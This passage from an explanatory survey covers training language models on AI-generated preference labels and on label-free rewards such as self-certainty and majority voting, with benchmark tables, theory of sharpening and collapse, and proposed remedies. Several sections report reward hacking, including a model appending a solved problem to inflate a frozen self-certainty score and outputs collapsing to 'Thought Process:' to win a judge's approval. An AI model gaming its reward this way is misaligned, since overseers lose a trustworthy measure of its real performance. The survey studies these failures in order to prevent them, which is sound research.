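The student's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 30.7% to 47.0%, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Even when the labeller had 0.5 billion parameters and DPO had not visibly improved it, the student's Arena-Hard score rose to 45.0%. This fits Razin and colleagues' result that a log-ratio can rank answers well even when the model rarely writes good ones. Zhu and colleagues say they cannot explain why the student improves so much more than its labeller.

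The effect depends on what kind of training changed the labeller. Using the difference between the small model's base and instruction-tuned versions to train the larger base model raised the larger model's Arena-Hard score only from 7.7% to 9.3%.

### What the student inherits

A student trained on a labeller's log-ratio learns whatever training changed in the labeller, even if the change is unrelated to quality. Zhu and colleagues showed this by training a small model to write summaries within a fixed range of lengths. A larger student learned the length rule from the small model's log-ratio about as well as a model trained on the rule directly.

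Training on a model's scores can unintentionally teach the student to write longer answers. Kim and colleagues' method gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a raw win rate of 34.8%, compared with 25.4% after DPO on the seed labels alone. The length-corrected rates were 25.0% and 24.2%, so most of the apparent gain probably came from longer answers. Lee and colleagues found that training on either AI or human labels lengthened answers, but the models trained on each still beat the starting model after a correction for length.

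Students also pick up stylistic habits. In Lee and colleagues' study, students trained on AI labels wrote some summaries that had run-on sentences or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the original post had not asked this. Students trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details. In a small blind comparison of 70 examples, the two sets of summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence. With too much training, the Constitutional AI assistant became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A labeller that favours its own style could reinforce such habits.

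As with ICM's labels, consistent errors are more likely to spread to the trained model than random ones. Random errors do especially little harm when the two answers are almost equally good. The scoring model's values can spread too, since reward models keep some of the leanings of the language models they are built from. Lee and colleagues warn that training on AI labels may amplify the labeller's biases, and recommend expert human labels in fields such as medicine and law.

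Measuring how often a student model agrees with its labeller on familiar data would not reveal these problems, so *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests students on kinds of preference that differ from those in their training data. The students have about eight billion parameters and are trained on labels from models with one to two billion.

### When a student can label for itself

A student model can learn as much from its own labels as from another model's if it can already tell its better answers from its worse ones. Garg and colleagues' Mistral model, for example, learned about as much from its own judgments as from the labels of a trained reward model of similar size. In Lee and colleagues' dialogue task, the student trained on its own direct scores beat the starting model slightly more often than the student trained on a much larger model's labels did, although the researchers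 did not compare the two students directly.

One advantage of self-labelling is that the labeller changes along with the student. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, PairRM and the model's own log-ratio were about equally useful in the first round, but the log-ratio was much more useful in the second. They suggest that the student's answers had become less like those PairRM was trained on.

A strong outside labeller can still work much better than self-labelling. In the experiments with likely user replies, Llama-3-8B gained far more from labels by ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million preference pairs, than from its own labels. Self-labelling is therefore most attractive when the only alternative is a weak or outdated reward model, and for a few rounds at most.

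### Current laboratory practice

AI companies now use models' judgements, usually verdicts, as rewards in large training runs. Lambert describes how AI feedback spread from preference pairs to rubrics, which are written criteria for tasks without checkable answers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this approach for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. K2 acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing a research report, and according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, it compares answers in pairs. For mathematics and programming tasks, the reward depends on whether the answer is right. Moonshot AI also uses K2's attempts at these tasks to keep updating the critic, which ties its judgement to evidence from outside the model.

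DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models by training separate expert models for different subjects, then combining their skills in one model through on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer and learns to match an expert's probabilities for each token, without using preference labels. This resembles the self-distillation methods described earlier, except that the expert's advantage over the student comes from its own training instead of extra information in the prompt.

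Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services, reports that V4 had more than ten such teachers. It also says that for tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with a generative one, which reduced the need for human labels but didn't remove it. An AI-written news summary, PulseAugur's *DeepSeek-V4 trains with novel routing and reward methods*, says that V4 judged its own answers, but this is less certain.

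## Reinforcement learning on a model's own score

Most of the training signals described so far contain some information from outside the model being trained, such as another model's labels, earlier preference data or an error message. Some researchers instead use reinforcement learning to reward a model for its own confidence or for consistency among its answers. This often raises mathematics scores at first, but long training runs usually leave the model more confident and less accurate than it was at the start.

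### Four rewards without labels

| Reward | What the developer computes |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | The product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Negative entropy | Minus the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the answer |
| Self-certainty | The KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the next-token distribution, averaged over the answer |
| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among several attempts, otherwise 0 |

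With a vocabulary of n tokens, the self-certainty at one position is

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/n) × Σ log(n × p(v)), summing over every token v

Every token counts equally in this sum, so the score depends heavily on how firmly the model rules out unlikely tokens. Here are three invented distributions over a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Next-token probabilities | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
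| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 | −0.43 | 1.19 |
| 0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | −0.71 | 2.42 |

The second distribution is the most confident by entropy. The third is the most confident by self-certainty because the model gives two of the tokens almost no probability, even though it has no clear preference between the other two.

Neither measure depends directly on which token the model then picks. An improbable word reduces measured confidence only if it makes the following words harder to predict. Confidence is therefore even further from preference than log-likelihood is. It reflects how few continuations seem possible, not whether one answer ranks above another. For example, most people can complete "the early bird catches the" with near certainty, whether or not they like the proverb.

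### Intuitor

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models with self-certainty as the only reward, a method they call Intuitor. They used GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, with this reward in place of the usual check against the correct answer. The model made seven attempts at each problem, and the KL penalty had a β of 0.005.

The training data was 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection, without their answers. Results for the base model Qwen2.5-3B, in per cent, were:

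| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO with majority voting | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In this table, Intuitor is 2 to 3 points behind GRPO in mathematics, although Zhao and colleagues write in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version that it matches GRPO. The gap is still small for a method that never sees a reference answer. Intuitor's lead in writing code depends on the training setup and the model. Without the KL penalty, its LiveCodeBench score was 8.1%, lower than before training, and with Qwen2.5-7B it was 19.0% against 20.0% for GRPO. On CRUXEval-O, Intuitor still led by about 4 points with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

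Much of the improvement must come from abilities the models already had. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it started so low because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Unlabelled problems are very unlikely to have taught it school mathematics. Intuitor failed to raise the near-zero accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, probably because that model had no prior exposure to the chat format.

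The scorer has to change along with the model. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the base model, the model being trained began exploiting the score after about 100 updates. It appended a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. They saw no such exploitation when they used the current model as the scorer.

However, a live scorer only delays the problem. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on three models in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, and accuracy rose early and later declined in all three. In the runs they report for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising.

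### Training on the endogenous reward

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the endogenous reward, and they offer a theorem on why it should help. A model that imitates text makes a small error at each token. An error can lead to a context that the training text rarely covered, where the model makes further errors. In the worst case, the total loss grows with the square of the answer's length H. Theorem 2 states that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward reduces this to a linear dependence. Ignoring constant factors:

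loss of the imitating model ≤ H² × ε

loss after reinforcement learning ≤ H × ε

The loss is the expert writers' true reward minus the model's, and ε is the same worst-case error as in Theorem 1. For 200-token answers and an ε of 0.0001, the limits on the loss are 4 and 0.02, where no answer can earn more than 200.

Both figures are upper limits, so the theorem doesn't prove that training improves a given model. The original model may lose far less than its limit allows.

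The result also assumes that writers are near-optimal. The endogenous reward ranks answers by log-likelihood, and the theorem's training objective has no bonus for variety, so the ideal trained model always gives the most probable answer. If frequency reflects quality, that answer is close to the best one, and always giving it is at least as good as imitating the whole range of human answers. But the trained model will always repeat a misconception if it is more common than the truth.

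Li and colleagues also show that a second round gains nothing. The trained model is already the best possible one for its reward, and an endogenous reward computed from that trained model would again have the same model as its optimum. The theory therefore predicts a single improvement and rules out a continuing cycle. (Real training stops short of the optimum, so another round could still move a real model further in the same direction.)

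They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems, using a frozen copy of it to score answers. The trained model's average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

### How much of the gain is formatting

A few months earlier, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had tested the same untrained model on the same five benchmarks. They compared prompts in Qwen's chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the reply, with prompts that contained only the question:

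| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, template (Li and colleagues) | 19.0 | 42.3 | 63.0 | 12.1 | 28.4 | 33.0 |
| Trained, template (Li and colleagues) | 20.4 | 49.4 | 67.4 | 22.8 | 34.2 | 38.8 |
| Untrained, template (Liu, Chen and colleagues) | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| Untrained, question only (Liu, Chen and colleagues) | 20.0 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 |

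(The published table gives 0.2 for the last AIME score, but the average of 38.2 requires 20.0.)

The trained model's scores almost match those of the untrained model without the template. The comparison isn't exact, because Liu, Chen and colleagues always chose the most probable token, while Li and colleagues sampled with some randomness. Still, it suggests that training mostly taught the model to do with the template what it could already do without one. An example from Li and colleagues is consistent with this. Before training, the model failed to solve a problem, drifted into nonsense and began to write Python code. Afterwards, it gave a short, clear solution.

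Li and colleagues did not compare their reward with a random one, which matters especially for this model. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers.

Researchers disagree about the reason. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes Qwen2.5 models retrieve memorised answers. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards mainly change the entropy of a model's output, through a rule that limits the size of each update. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), coin-toss rewards raised the accuracy of an OLMo-2 model from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though random tokens had replaced the training questions. The gain depended on the prompt still containing the instruction to solve a mathematics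 problem.

Random rewards can help so much that a gain of 5.8 points is weak evidence that the endogenous reward gives higher scores to better mathematics. They don't always help, though, and they severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

### Sharpening with two answers

Formatting and sharpening can be the same process. If a model sometimes solves a problem cleanly and sometimes rambles, and the clean solutions score higher, training makes them more frequent. To illustrate sharpening, suppose a model answers a problem with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If the reward is majority voting, A usually receives it, so training makes A more frequent.

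1. The model makes many attempts, and A wins the vote.
2. Every attempt that ended in A earns a reward of 1, and every attempt that ended in B earns 0.
3. Training raises the probability of A and lowers that of B.
4. In the next round, A wins by a larger margin.

He and colleagues calculate the effect from the RLHF objective. If A has probability p, the best possible update gives it

new p = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

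With β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7:

| Full updates | Probability of A (%) | Accuracy if A is right (%) | Accuracy if B is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 92 | 92 | 8 |
| 3 | 97 | 97 | 3 |
| 5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0.4 |

The calculation is the same whether or not A is right. A real training step moves only part of the way, but He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 100%, provided that the majority answer never changes and each step raises its share. With few attempts, B can win the vote by chance. In eight attempts, it wins about 29% of the time if a coin toss settles ties.

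Log-likelihood rewards have a similar effect. If the reward is log π₀(y | x), the optimal solution to the RLHF objective raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales. With β = 0.1, a 60 to 40 split between two answers becomes 98.9 to 1.1. But majority voting counts all wordings of a final answer together, while likelihood scores each wording separately. In the earlier example, where the correct answer has 60 phrasings and the wrong answer has only one, rewarding the majority answer moves the model towards the correct answer, while rewarding sequence probability moves it towards the wrong one.

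Sharpening can raise average accuracy without adding knowledge. Suppose a model splits 60 to 40 between a right and a wrong answer on each of 100 problems, and its majority answer is right on 70 of them. Training it to always give the majority answer raises its average accuracy from 54% to 70%, but its accuracy on the other 30 problems falls from 40% to zero.

He et al. saw this amplification when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-likelihood per token as the reward. The model's most probable answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had favoured at the start.

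Training a model on one problem can correct its answer to another. The researchers trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-scoring attempt was mostly wrong. Its answers to two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. A general habit, such as finishing a calculation cleanly, might explain this, but the experiment did not identify the cause.

### The rise and the fall

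To study longer training, He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With majority voting as the reward, accuracy on three competition benchmarks at first matched or exceeded that of a model trained on correct answers. Accuracy then fell even as the reward kept rising. They tried five rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

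The failures took different forms:

- Sequence probability led to ever shorter answers, because each extra token lowers the product.
- Negative entropy and average log-likelihood led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

Zhao and colleagues had seen similar failures. Rewarding total log-likelihood quickly shortened the answers, rewarding average log-likelihood made them too long, and rewarding low entropy made one small model print the same character for every prompt.

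How long a model can train on its own majority-vote reward before it collapses may predict how much it would gain from ordinary training on correct answers. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which the accuracy of the majority-vote reward drops below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on correct answers, and the collapse step predicted this gain better than how often a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Measuring the collapse step took less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven models on correct answers.

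The researchers say the measure requires no correct answers. Training needs none, but finding the step requires them because the definition compares the majority-vote reward with the true reward. Seven models is also a small sample.

### Why many problems collapse together

The two-answer example explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. If training only pushed the model towards its majority answer on each problem, accuracy would level off at the share of problems where that answer is right, so something else must cause the fall.

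He et al. trained on random subsets of the problems, varying the subset size and running 600 steps on each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model learned to earn the reward without being right. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. With 32 problems, its outputs moved about half as far from the original model's as with 512. Training on the 40 problems of a test set was also stable and improved accuracy on a second test. Training on 32 problems chosen so that almost every majority vote was wrong still improved scores on other problems, which is further evidence that the early gains need not come from correct rewards.

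Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size by the parameters that problems share. In a simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, "+" and "−", and the log odds of "+" on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The term uᵢ applies only to problem i, v is a bias towards "+" that affects every problem, and λ is the strength of that effect. At first, the model favours "+" on half the problems and the other answer on the rest. Two processes then compete. Through uᵢ, the model increasingly favours the answer it already prefers on each problem. Meanwhile, v shifts slightly by chance, say towards "+". More of the undecided problems then produce a majority for "+", training rewards those answers, and v moves further towards "+".

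With N problems, each uᵢ receives 1/N of the training signal, while v receives signal from every problem. Adding problems therefore keeps each problem undecided for longer, which gives the shared bias more time to grow. With three attempts per vote, the bias can grow through problems where the probability of "+" is between about 21% and 79%, and a 60 to 40 split is well within that range.

The bias wins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

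N_c = log(1/δ) / (λ² × log(F* / F(a)))

Here δ is the size of the initial random bias, F(a) is how fast a problem sharpens at its starting confidence, and F* is that speed at the edge of the dangerous range. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 62% for each problem's favourite answer, the threshold was about 536 problems. With fewer problems, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. With far more, every problem ended with the same answer, so accuracy fell to 50% while the reward approached its maximum. Doubling λ lowers the threshold by a factor of four to five.

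Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to judge which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. A version with no parameter that could push all answers the same way never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared bias back. This is good evidence that the mechanism is real. Ding could rank the runs fairly well by their risk of collapse using measurements taken before the label-free training began, but the predictions greatly underestimated how often collapse would happen. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

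### Proposed remedies

Ding's theory suggests weakening whatever the problems share, for instance by standardising the answer format or freezing the parameters that favour particular answer tokens. Another option is to start with problems the model is already confident about, or to train on small groups of problems. Ding did not test this second idea.

A third remedy adds a bonus for varied answers across the batch, so a model scores lower if it gives the same answer to every problem. This prevented collapse in the simplified model. In the Transformer, it kept the two answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another shared pattern unrelated to the task.

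Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, instead reward the answers that would change the model's parameters least if the model trained on them. For Qwen2.5-7B, their method, VIGOR, beat Intuitor by 3.3 points in mathematics and 1.9 in code.

Lu and colleagues kept self-certainty but stopped averaging it over the whole answer. They had found that rewarding only the most certain tenth of an answer's tokens gave quick gains and a steep later decline, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), sorts each answer's tokens by certainty and compares answers at several points along this ranking. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of its rivals, and a win over a rival requires a lead at enough of those points. Average accuracies on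 12 mathematics and science benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| VIGOR | 21.6 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| SIF | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

Lu and colleagues report SIF's results from the end of training, but the other methods' results from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which hides any later decline. This makes SIF's lead over Intuitor more impressive. Its lead over GRPO with correct answers on both Qwen models is harder to interpret, because a model can hardly learn more mathematics from a reward that contains no information about correctness than from correct answers. Better formatting, or settings that happened to suit SIF, may account for part of the difference.

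### Rewards anchored outside the model

He et al. expect more from rewards based on checks such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, which don't become easier to pass as the model becomes more confident.

In their own experiment, He and colleagues anchored the reward less firmly, using the model's verdicts on its own solutions. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is much harder than checking one. The reward became less accurate at around step 200, when the model began to exploit its own judge, but its accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just above 60% to over 80%, while the base version improved with only one of two judging prompts. He and colleagues class this reward as external, although the verdicts come from the model itself. The result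 mainly shows that self-judgement can work when solutions are easy to check.

External checkers make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers, and a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In one study they cite, a judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

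Confidence rewards are especially open to this second kind of error, because a model can always raise its confidence by repeating itself or by giving every problem the same answer. They may still be useful as preparation for training with correct answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass with Intuitor and then one with correct answers, and it reached 67.2% on MATH500. Two passes with correct answers gave 64.4%, and averaging the two signals throughout training gave 63.2%.

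### From mathematics to helpfulness and values

Sharpening works the same way on any question. If 60% of a model's answers to a moral dilemma recommend honesty and 40% recommend tact, rewarding the more common recommendation pushes the share recommending honesty towards 100%. Concentrating on one answer is at least sometimes the goal in mathematics, but advice to a grieving friend can take many good forms, and a model that always gives the same advice has become worse even if that advice is acceptable. The same process would turn a slight political leaning into one that appears in every answer.

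The early gains may also carry over to other tasks. After Qwen3-14B was trained with Intuitor on mathematics alone, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4.1 judged answers to general instructions, rose from 29.2% to 40.1%. This base model had little practice as a chatbot, so the improvement could again come largely from learning to answer in the expected form.

Detecting the later decline is much harder outside mathematics. Because every problem had a known answer, He and colleagues could see when accuracy fell. For helpfulness or values, a developer would see only the rising reward. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. Majority voting also needs final answers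 that a program can compare, and a letter of condolence, for example, has no such answer.

Several of the safeguards therefore depend on human judgement again. Choosing the best checkpoint, stopping before the decline and measuring the Model Collapse Step all require answers of known quality. Li and colleagues suggest using the endogenous reward for most of the training signal and correcting it periodically with a small amount of reliable feedback from people or fixed rules. They have not tested how much feedback this would require.
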